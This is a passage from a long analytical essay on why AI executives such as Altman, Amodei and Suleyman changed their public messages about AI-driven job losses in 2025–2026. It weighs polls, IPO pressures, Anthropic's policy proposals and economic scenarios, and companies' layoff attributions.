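It is much less clear that talk about jobs caused the opposition. Data Center Watch says the campaigns focus on energy, water, land use and utility bills. One resident quoted in Fortune complained that the cost of new infrastructure falls on "the consumers of the utility." RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job loss. In the same poll, 37 percent would support a new data center in their area, but only 23 percent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill.

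A company that wanted to win over a town would therefore do better to promise low electricity bills than to reassure people about accountants' jobs. Fear for jobs may have made people less willing to accept the other drawbacks, but Gizmodo doesn't show that it did.

The protests at graduation ceremonies were more closely connected to work. In spring 2026, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he discussed AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that students at the University of Central Florida booed another speaker, Gloria Caulfield, and that graduates elsewhere booed a college president after the AI system announcing their names skipped some of them. The last protest was about a faulty system, so not all of the booing was about jobs.

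Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded in early June with a long post, *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026). He called the reaction "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector" and described Princeton seniors whose class jackets were labeled "100 percent human." The Next Web objected that he offered no concrete changes and expected the graduates to adapt.

Smith's post is more candid than the extracts in Gizmodo suggest. He wrote that AI will displace some jobs, that it is automating tasks in entry-level positions, and that technology companies are under pressure to reduce headcount to help pay for AI. He also stated his company's interest: "If the world's people don't have jobs, then neither do we." Microsoft charges for much of its software by the user, so it would lose revenue if office workers lost their jobs. That interest existed long before 2026, so it can't explain why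 he wrote the post when he did. The booing can explain the timing, as Smith himself said.

A month later, Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 roles. Its chief people officer said they were "not being replaced by AI," Axios reports. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, told Axios that being seen as working hard to replace employees with software can "taint" a company. The old message can therefore also hurt employers, who need people to apply for their jobs.

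### The stock listings

By mid-June, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public, and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had completed the biggest initial public offering in history, according to Gizmodo. A company that lists its shares needs the confidence of ordinary savers and pension funds as well as venture capitalists. The Next Web wrote that companies do not sell "a jobs apocalypse to retail investors."

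Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* makes this case by pointing to investors and regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic might each be worth close to $1 trillion, and large funds prefer steady growth. Regulators might look harder at a company whose product could cause mass unemployment, which could delay a listing. This is plausible, but the article attributes it to unnamed analysts. The article also says that Amodei has acknowledged his predictions were incorrect, but it includes no quote in which he does so.

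The listings could explain the behavior of only a few of the people involved. Of the four men Gizmodo compares, only Altman and Lehane work for a company that was preparing to list. Microsoft and Nvidia had been public for decades, so Suleyman and Huang had no offering to protect. Musk's company had the biggest listing, yet Gizmodo doesn't quote him changing his message. Angelo mentions Musk's view that AI will make work optional, which is not a promise that people will keep their jobs.

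### Were the earlier warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics say the old message was marketing too. In April, Gizmodo called the industry's warnings about AI "as much a sales tactic" as a sincere prediction. David Stout (2026) makes the fullest version of this argument in *The billion-dollar justification*, published in February, before most of the executives had changed their tone. He argues that AI companies have raised so much money that they have to promise a transformed economy, and that a product that makes people 20 percent faster "is not going to cut it."

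Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and does 20 percent more work with AI. The extra work is worth roughly $20,000, so the employer won't pay more than that for the software. If the software replaces the employee, the employer might pay up to $100,000. An investor who believes in replacement can therefore justify valuing the AI company five times as high.

Stout also points out that the companies predicting the end of software engineering were still hiring thousands of engineers. This is a fair challenge to claims that the end is near, though a company might hire engineers today so that it needs fewer in five years.

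Stout is the founder and chief executive of webAI, an AI company that competes for customers and investors with the firms he criticizes. His article ends by recommending AI in the hands of individuals and organizations instead of "distant systems," a criticism of his larger rivals. This doesn't make him wrong, but his closing question, "who benefits from you believing that?", also applies to his own article, since webAI could benefit if readers agree with him.

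Smith made a similar claim about start-ups in Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026). He said that entrepreneurs can raise money more easily when people expect AI's impact to come soon, but that the change would take 25 years, "not two-and-a-half." After 33 years at Microsoft, he knows how the industry raises money, but he too was talking about other companies. Four months earlier, his colleague Suleyman had predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Microsoft didn't need venture capital, so fundraising is a poor explanation for that forecast, although Suleyman may have had customers in mind.

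It is hard to argue both that executives made frightening forecasts to attract investors and that they dropped them to help sell shares. If such forecasts attract investors, a company about to go public should want more of them. The Next Web, which thinks both messages were partly public relations, says the gloom "flattered the technology" and the optimism "flatters the IPO." That explanation requires the audience to have changed from venture capitalists looking for an enormous payoff to a wider public that also votes and works in offices. This may well have happened. But a theory that attributes both gloom and optimism to the same motive needs independent evidence about who the executives were trying to please, because otherwise it could explain anything they said.

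### The order of events

The critics' third premise, about timing, is the easiest to check. The table lists executives' statements alongside the pressures on them and the layoffs.

| Date | What executives said | Polls, opposition, listings and layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | Amodei warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells staff that AI will shrink the workforce. | In April, 56% in Quinnipiac University's poll expected fewer job opportunities. |
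| August 2025 | Altman says "some classes of jobs will totally go away" but calls new graduates lucky. | 71% worry about permanent job losses, Davis reports. |
| January 2026 | Amodei repeats his forecast. Other executives at Davos doubt it. | Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs. |
| February 2026 | Suleyman gives most white-collar tasks 12 to 18 months. Jassy talks about AI creating jobs. | Data-center opposition surges throughout the first quarter. |
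| March 2026 | | 46% of voters view AI negatively; 70% of adults expect fewer job opportunities. |
| April 2026 | Lehane criticizes irresponsible talk. | A man allegedly attacks Altman's home. |
| May 2026 | Amodei says companies can use AI to do more instead of cutting staff. Altman is "delighted to be wrong." | Students boo AI. Meta begins cutting 8,000 jobs. |
| June 2026 | Smith answers the graduates. Suleyman says "tasks" never meant "jobs." Bezos predicts a labor shortage. Amodei says lasting job loss remains possible. | OpenAI and Anthropic have filed to list, and SpaceX has listed. 53% fear for a job in their household. |
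| July 2026 | Microsoft says AI isn't replacing the roles it is cutting. | Microsoft cuts about 4,800 roles. |
| August 2026 | | Employers have attributed nearly 113,000 announced job cuts to AI so far in 2026. |
| September–October 2026 | Altman says the next models will be "sobering" and that AI will handle "wide swaths" of current jobs. | |
| Early December 2026 | Suleyman's February forecast is still two months from its earliest deadline. | |

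Suleyman's case fits the critics' argument best. His forecast had a deadline in 2027, so nothing in the labor market between February and June could have refuted it, and he can't have been responding to its failure. But the politics of AI had changed a lot in those months. He told The Verge that his beliefs hadn't changed. If that's true, the two interviews differed only in emphasis, as the critics allege.

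Altman's timing also fits this explanation. He spoke in Sydney a few weeks after the attack on his home, while graduates were booing AI, and OpenAI had filed to go public by mid-June. But the forecast he withdrew had also had three years to come true. Because the pressure and the evidence arrived together, the timing can't be used to tell which one changed his message.

Some executives were optimistic about jobs before the spring polls and the booing, so this explanation does not fit them. Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*, reported in January that few of the corporate leaders he met there agreed with Amodei. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, told him it was hiring more entry-level graduates than ever because they learn AI tools quickly. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said AI had made it profitable to do tax work for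 mid-sized companies, opening a $6 billion market "without firing a single employee."

This evidence is limited because Kahn was reporting an impression, and the people he names weren't the ones whose tone Gizmodo says had changed. Cognizant and EY also sell services that help other companies adopt AI, so they had their own reasons to be cheerful. Still, Davos shows that an executive could doubt fast job losses in January 2026 without a public relations crisis prompting them to do so.

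OpenAI's own campaign was also under way by then. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that Lehane published an "AI populist" agenda that month, while at Davos, promising that the gains from AI would reach "working people." The agenda came four months before Altman said he had been wrong about entry-level jobs. If reassurance was a strategy, OpenAI began it before the spring polls, perhaps because it expected trouble.

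Anthropic is the hardest case to explain by the share listings. Like OpenAI, it was preparing to sell shares, and if gloom about jobs frightens investors, Amodei had a strong reason to keep quiet. He softened his tone in May, when he described a more hopeful path for companies that use AI to do more. But in June, with the listing under way, he renewed the warning in an essay. He wrote that he had raised the alarm so that governments and companies could adapt, and that lasting job loss was still possible, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's July story.

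A critic could reply that warnings suit Anthropic, because its reputation rests on taking the dangers of AI seriously. Smith came close to saying this when he told Axios that anyone who wants a global treaty to slow AI down should "take your foot off the accelerator yourself." If so, a listing doesn't push every company toward optimism, and the critics have to explain why it pushed OpenAI that way. Altman's gloomier remarks in September and October raise the same problem, because he made them months after OpenAI filed. However, telling investors that a new model will be "sobering" also tells them that it is powerful.

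### What a motive can show

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies work and technology, offered the Journal two guesses. He said executives might have noticed that the labor market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, and might also have realized that it is "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy." Tech Brew called the timing of the change "convenient" and quoted only the second guess, which makes Autor sound more cynical than he was.

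His two explanations support each other. Executives who are sure of an unpopular warning may keep repeating it despite the pressure, to prepare people. When the predicted job losses don't arrive on time, they become less sure, and enduring the pressure begins to seem pointless. On this account, neither the evidence nor the pressure would have been enough by itself to change the message.

Altman told CNBC after the Sydney conference that the companies he knows that adopt AI most aggressively are also the ones hiring the most. Customers who are nervous about layoffs would like to hear that, and OpenAI profits if they then buy more AI. Altman may also have been sincere, and accurate about the companies he knows.

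A motive to say something makes the statement weaker evidence of what the speaker thinks, but not evidence of the opposite. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to believe or doubt that most jobs will survive. If the executive has nothing to gain, he might say so 80 percent of the time when he believes it and 10 percent of the time when he doesn't. After hearing him say it, the observer should be 89 percent confident that he means it. If his company is about to list its shares, he might say it 90 percent of the time when he believes it and 60 percent of the time when he doesn't. The observer's confidence should then be only 60 percent, which is still higher than the 50 percent before he spoke. These numbers are invented, but the observer's confidence will rise whenever a believer is more likely than a doubter to make the statement.

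If the old warnings helped to raise money, anyone who discounts the new optimism because it is profitable has the same reason to discount those warnings, rather than treat them as admissions of what executives really believed. Motives can change what people believe as well as what they say, since people are quicker to accept a conclusion that suits them. Altman could have been entirely sincere in Sydney and still have accepted good news on less evidence than he would have required for bad news.

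To show that executives don't believe the new message, critics would need to find them saying or doing something different out of public view. An internal forecast of large job losses, dated the same month as a cheerful interview, would be strong evidence. So would a sales presentation offering customers smaller payrolls, or a hiring plan based on AI replacing most junior staff. A memo recommending the new message because of poll results would show that the polls drove the change, though its author might still believe the message. Securities filings are also useful, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them.

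This case would be weaker, and an executive would deserve more trust, if the executive had given the same optimistic forecast privately before it was convenient, or kept to it after it began to hurt the company.

Gizmodo cites leaked audio in which Zuckerberg reportedly said that Meta was recording its own employees to train its models because they are "really smart people." This is good evidence that Meta wants to automate some of its employees' work. Gizmodo infers that they "will soon be shown the door," but Meta would also have to decide that it had no other work for them, and Zuckerberg doesn't mention any such decision in the remarks Gizmodo quotes.

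## The case for continuing to warn about job losses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, kept warning about job losses after Altman had dropped his forecast and Suleyman had narrowed his. Amodei thinks most of the danger is still ahead and that governments need time to prepare.

### The forecast and its deadline

People still quote a forecast that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made in an interview published on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He also told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

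The forecast period for the losses, counted from that interview, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. If law firms and banks stopped hiring juniors but the graduates found other work, the first half of the forecast would be right and the second wrong.

Later reports make it easy to lose track of the original deadline. In November 2025, Dario Amodei repeated his forecast on *60 Minutes*, and CBS News gave the period as "within the next five years." On 25 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) presented much the same warning as news. But Public TV had already quoted him on a possible "serious employment crisis" in an article that includes a social media post from 18 May. Anyone who counts five years from the IBTimes UK article gets a deadline in late 2031, a year and a half after the one he set.

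### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

Amodei gave his reasons at length on 26 January 2026, in an essay that Fortune's AI editor recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. (This was Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.) Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts with what happened to farming:

1. Better plows made farmers faster at parts of the job, and their wages rose.
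2. Threshing machines and seed drills then did some parts entirely, and farmers did more of the rest. Even if machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent.
3. Combine harvesters eventually did almost everything. Farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices.

The second step keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times the output, and the third works only if workers have other jobs to move to. Amodei thinks AI could follow the same course but would "bet pretty strongly against it," for four reasons.

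The first is speed. In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Workers and employers can't adjust that fast. He accepts that speed alone would make the transition more painful but wouldn't prevent an eventual recovery.

He also points to the range of human thinking that AI covers. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could once have tried the others, but AI affects all three at once. It may also be able to do whatever new jobs the economy creates, which is why he calls it a "general labor substitute for humans."

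His third reason is that AI seems to advance from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre coders to very strong ones, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. People can learn new skills, but changing their general intellectual ability is much harder. He fears that those with lower ability could become an "underclass" with very low wages or no work.

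Finally, AI companies can automate the tasks that automation usually leaves for people. If workers still have to load raw material into a machine, and that takes 1 percent of the old effort, they can load enough for 100 times as many goods. But AI developers look for what a model does badly and train the next one to do it better. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this weakness was permanent, but developers soon fixed it.

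The case for lasting job loss depends mainly on whether developers can close nearly every gap and whether AI can also do the new jobs. If both happen, the last 10 percent of the job keeps shrinking and displaced workers have nowhere to move. The finger example doesn't prove that every gap will close, though. Training a model to draft better contracts doesn't make it legally responsible for its advice, and training can't remove a legal requirement such as the certification rule that protects court reporters.

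Amodei accepts the objection that many companies will adopt AI slowly, but says he allowed for this by giving a range of up to five years. Start-ups may also overtake companies that wait. He doubts that physical work will stay safe for long, since AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, but mentions that his sister found Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. This is a single anecdote, as is Altman's experience with his inbox, which supports the opposite view.

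The last objection is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or answer 100 calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer one call. The AI system could write ten reports in the time it takes to answer a call, while the person could write only one, so it makes sense for the person to answer calls. But an hour of that person's work saves only 36 seconds of AI time. If AI time costs $10 an hour, no employer would pay the person more than 10 cents for that hour, and the cost of arranging the work could easily exceed that. The person could earn $20 an hour only if AI time cost $2,000 an hour, which would require computing power to be extremely scarce.

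Amodei also argues, without the numbers, that comparative advantage guarantees some work but not a living wage. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, is more hopeful. It argues that people would still have some paid tasks even if AI did everything more productively, partly because people prefer human work in some cases and want a human's moral judgment in others. Amodei doesn't address the objection about moral judgment. But the paper claims only that some work would remain, which is compatible with a very large loss of work.

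### Whether Anthropic retreated

Reports conflict on Anthropic's position in May 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote on 5 May about Amodei's use of the Jevons paradox, and Business Chief later said he had acknowledged that his predictions were wrong. In July, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, said he had moderated his position in May and escalated again in June. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the two companies were moving further apart in late May. In the week Altman spoke in Sydney, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale."

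Amodei's remark that sounded like a retreat emphasized the hopeful part of an argument he had already made in his January essay, which resolves most of the conflict. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. This is the second step of the essay's farming example, with the same numbers. The essay, published more than three months before the remark, predicted that AI would go beyond that step. According to Fortune, he also added almost immediately that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption."

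Amodei did become less specific. His January essay repeats the forecast about half of entry-level jobs, although in one place it says AI would "disrupt" them, which is weaker than eliminating them. His June essay says there is a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, but gives no share of jobs, unemployment rate or date. Olah's "real possibility" is similarly vague. Anthropic didn't withdraw the warning, but by June Amodei's claim was harder to prove wrong.

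### Why job loss might be inherent, and what to do about it

Anthropic released Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* together with policy proposals on 10 June (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*). Amodei wrote that enduring job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology," because AI can do so much of what human minds do.

The general ability to read, reason and write that lets an AI system help a lawyer draft a contract may also let it draft the contract without her. The seller can't easily remove the second ability without losing the first. Amodei says that Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff, but that this may not be enough.

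In a footnote, he adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways labor markets recover. By his own reasoning in January, pace can explain a severe shock but not a permanent one, so the claim that losses would last has to depend on how broad AI's abilities are.

The accompanying framework, by Anthropic (2026), matches remedies to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks.

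| Remedy | How it would work | Unemployment level | Evidence and difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better statistics | Governments measure AI use and its effects on workers; AI companies must report how customers use their products | Any | One company's data can't describe the whole economy |
| Wage insurance | The government temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job | About 5% | An American study found that it raised employment and paid for itself; Canadian and German results were less encouraging |
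| Retention credits | Companies get tax credits for moving workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off | About 5% | Can save jobs in a shock, but can also prop up weak companies and attract fraud |
| Training grants | Public money pays for training linked to employers who are hiring | About 5% | Short programs of this kind have raised incomes; traditional government retraining has a mixed record |
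| Capital accounts | Americans receive investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies | About 5% | Too slow to help people who lose their jobs soon |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Extensions begin automatically in every state when unemployment rises | About 10% | Extra benefits in the last two recessions did little to discourage people from looking for work |
| Basic income | The government makes regular payments, perhaps funded by taxes on AI or capital gains | Above historical peaks | Anthropic lists it as a candidate but isn't ready to advocate it |

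The capital accounts would grow too slowly to help with the job losses Amodei forecasts. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $7,600 in 30. That might help a child born in 2026 but not an accountant who loses a job in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the accounts must start early to be worth anything later.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, Anthropic promises $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship program. But most of the remedies need legislation, and Gizmodo pointed out that nobody knew how the Trump administration would respond.

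### Slowing down

Under the framework, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to manage how quickly companies displace workers if unemployment reached about 10 percent. The rules would have to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September because of safety concerns. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he described the rate of progress as a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down." PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him explaining that an extra year or two could go into alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. His remarks aren't evidence that he had become more worried about jobs.

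In early December, Amodei said AI deployment might need to slow because of the risk to employment, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 7 December. He also thought a worldwide pause was worth considering if countries could verify it, but opposed a pause by the United States alone. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) words the point about jobs more cautiously, reporting that employment risks "could affect" when companies introduce AI.

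This largely repeats the June position, including the objection to slowing down alone, but neither report mentions the June threshold of 10 percent unemployment. He may now favor acting sooner, or the reports, which are both very short, may have left out the condition.

### Three scenarios for 2030

On 9 September, Anthropic's economists published a model of how AI might change the American economy by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes three scenarios. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the assumptions behind them in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which they say are not predictions.

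The model separates knowledge workers, the 62 percent of workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations, from everyone else. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by how often people use AI for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of tasks and people use it 60 percent of the time, so AI has a part in 30 percent of all work. The model then makes assumptions about how much of that work AI does alone and how many new tasks appear for people.

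| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
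| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
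| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Unemployment depends heavily on how easily people can change occupations. In the model, a knowledge worker's search for other kinds of work is normally 17 percent as effective as a search for knowledge work. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent, because so many people would be looking at once for jobs they weren't trained for.

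Unemployment passes 10 percent, the level at which Anthropic would support slowing AI's rollout, only in the extreme scenario. Even there, it stays near the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range that Amodei forecast in 2025. In the substantial scenario, the economy loses almost 4 percent of its knowledge jobs, but overall unemployment remains below 5 percent, so a policy triggered only by high unemployment would do little for the people affected.

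Total wages in the extreme scenario are about what they would have been without AI, so almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, would restore knowledge workers' income. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says such rapid growth would give governments options "unimaginable today" and advises them to "get ready to spend."

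The results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If companies can't add computers and other capital as easily as the model assumes, it could be 9.2 percent lower. The model also leaves out advanced robots and the fall in spending that follows mass layoffs, either of which could make the losses worse. But some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme case more of a thought experiment than a scenario.

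Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about what they expected from AI. When it put their answers into the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario, and about one person in ten gave answers consistent with the extreme one.

Some employers share Amodei's sense of urgency. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'This revolution is happening in years, not decades'*, reports that Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, predicted on 30 September that "some form of AGI," meaning AI that can work across many fields, would arrive in six to 18 months. Schulman argued that it would come too fast for labor markets and training systems to absorb in the usual way, and that Verizon, which has more than 250,000 employees and contractors, would have to replace "very defined roles" with a more fluid organization. He didn't say in those remarks how many of those people Verizon would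 need.

### Objections to the warning

One objection is that the warning advertises the product. Maruf noted in 2025, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, that Amodei's company sells the technology he was warning about. The phrase "general labor substitute" may frighten workers, but it is also about the strongest sales pitch a company could make to employers.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He wrote in June that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. The policies he supports are better evidence of his sincerity. He favors taxes that Anthropic would have to pay, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic also published a scenario in which AI touches only 4 percent of work, which does little to promote its products.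 None of this is conclusive, since his competitors would face the same taxes and rules, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one, but someone who only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to ask for these policies.

Another objection, which Huang makes about radiologists, is that warnings scare people away from useful careers. Amodei replies that he is trying to help policymakers and companies prepare, and that he isn't a "prophet of doom." But students hear his warnings too, and the warnings give them little to act on, because switching between finance, consulting and law won't help if AI affects all three at once.

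They can't get clear advice from the September model either. Anthropic's page lists nursing as a less exposed job that displaced office workers might move into, but Korinek and colleagues count healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, among the knowledge workers who face AI directly.

How much evidence a warning needs depends on what people are supposed to do about it. Suppose better statistics and a modern benefits system cost $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion in harm if mass displacement came. They would be worth the money if the chance of displacement were above 5 percent. A student who gives up accounting has to live with that choice whether or not the job losses come, and should want much better evidence. Amodei's arguments are strong enough to justify the statistics, but they aren't a sufficient basis for choosing a degree.

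Critics also say his timing has been wrong. In April 2026, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, wasn't convinced by the forecast, according to *Business Insider* (2026). Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below the modest scenario's. Lichtenberg reports that even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labor market in July.

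Amodei had answered part of this in January. He complained that some people overlooked his range of one to five years and thought he meant AI was already eliminating jobs, which he agreed was probably not happening. By early December 2026, only about six months of the four-year window between those dates had passed. The earliest date he allowed for had passed without mass unemployment. That counts against the faster versions of his forecast, but the forecast as a whole hasn't failed.

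Amodei can also point out that the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even the one that reaches 11.9 percent unemployment has a calm labor market in 2026. But that early calm is an assumption rather than a finding, because Korinek and colleagues start every scenario from the same conditions in mid-2026 and let the differences build up from there. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, its use and its productivity gains are growing. If all three grow quickly and knowledge workers still have little trouble finding jobs in 2028, Amodei will have much less reason to keep warning about 2030.

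## Whether companies stopped linking AI to job cuts

Employers have been crediting AI with reducing their need for workers since at least 2024. That year, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later boasted that Klarna could do "much more with less." In 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI had helped him reduce support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads."

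By the summer of 2026, some employers announcing layoffs said they weren't replacing workers with AI, though they said it was changing their work. The online marketplace Etsy said in August that its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI," although AI was changing the skills it needed. Patreon, through which fans pay artists and writers, cut 20 percent of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, said the decision didn't rest on a belief that AI could replace people, but he also said AI had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates. Axios contrasts these statements with the boasts from Klarna and Salesforce. It also reports that Microsoft denied AI was replacing the 4,800 roles it cut in July but said AI was changing how work gets done.

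An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to acknowledge "two truths": it wasn't replacing people, and it now needed people with different skills. Advisers interviewed for the article warn executives against presenting layoffs as an AI success, because a message that pleases investors can seem callous to staff.

Etsy denied that AI had driven its cuts, but Microsoft denied only that AI was replacing the roles, so AI could still have contributed in other ways. For example, if AI makes each of ten people 25 percent faster and the amount of work doesn't grow, eight can do all of it. The company can let two go and still say, fairly truthfully, that no software has taken over their roles.

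### Klarna, Amazon and Ford after their first claims

Klarna changed its position early. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said the company had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had fallen as a result, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It also kept the AI assistant. The reversal doesn't prove that the claim about 700 agents was false, because an assistant can handle as many conversations as 700 people without handling them all well enough.

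Klarna's reversal is also better evidence for Altman's idea of a "human part" than his own inbox is, because Klarna's customers were ordinary people with questions about payments, and the company would have saved money by leaving them all to the software.

Amazon gave conflicting explanations within months. Andy Jassy wrote a memo about a smaller workforce in June 2025, and the company announced 14,000 white-collar job cuts that October. Axios listed Amazon among employers that had cited AI. Within days of the announcement, Jassy told investors that the reason was the company's culture and that AI hadn't really driven the decision, at least not yet. Amazon also denied that AI was behind the 16,000 job cuts it announced in January 2026.

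Jassy's memo and the denials can all be true, because the memo was a forecast and the denials were about particular layoffs. But Amazon explained the October cuts differently in its announcement and on its investor call, so anyone recording the cause would have gotten a different answer depending on the source.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, warned in the summer of 2025 that AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar jobs. Ford doesn't sell AI, so he had no product to promote. But his warning was a forecast about office workers in general, not a plan for Ford's own staff.

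### Employers that kept crediting AI

Some executives kept linking layoffs to AI well into 2026. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he would rebuild the company around smaller, "AI-native" teams. An Axios article lists Block, Pinterest and Shopify among other companies that had tied restructuring to AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds Snap and Atlassian.

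TechRadar's opinion article *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story* argues that hype about AI is hiding deeper structural problems in financial technology. It reports that Block, a payments company, had shrunk to fewer than 6,000 employees by the end of August. PayPal was also cutting about a fifth of its workforce. If the whole industry is shrinking, "AI-native" reorganization may partly be a more hopeful way to describe ordinary downsizing.

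Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, was the least apologetic. Asked whether he would replace 80 percent of his staff again, he said, "Absolutely." *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* (Puri, 2026) reported his answer in June, the same month as Gizmodo's article. But Vaughan complained that his employees resisted AI. Dismissing people because they won't use a tool differs from dismissing them because the tool can do their work, though it is certainly a threat.

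In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts that month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Of these examples, Procter & Gamble's plan is closest to the "threat" in Gizmodo's headline, because the company told a specific group of employees, years in advance, that it would need fewer of them.

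### What the Challenger count measures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reasons employers give. It doesn't check whether the reasons are true, and some announced cuts never happen.

*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) gives the exact number of AI-attributed cuts for the year to the end of July, which Axios put at about 24 percent of all announced cuts. The latest report, Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, gives the overall totals through November, and Human Resources Director gives the AI figures. The numbers for August to October come from subtracting one published total from another, and are approximate where they depend on the rounded 24 percent.

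| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share |
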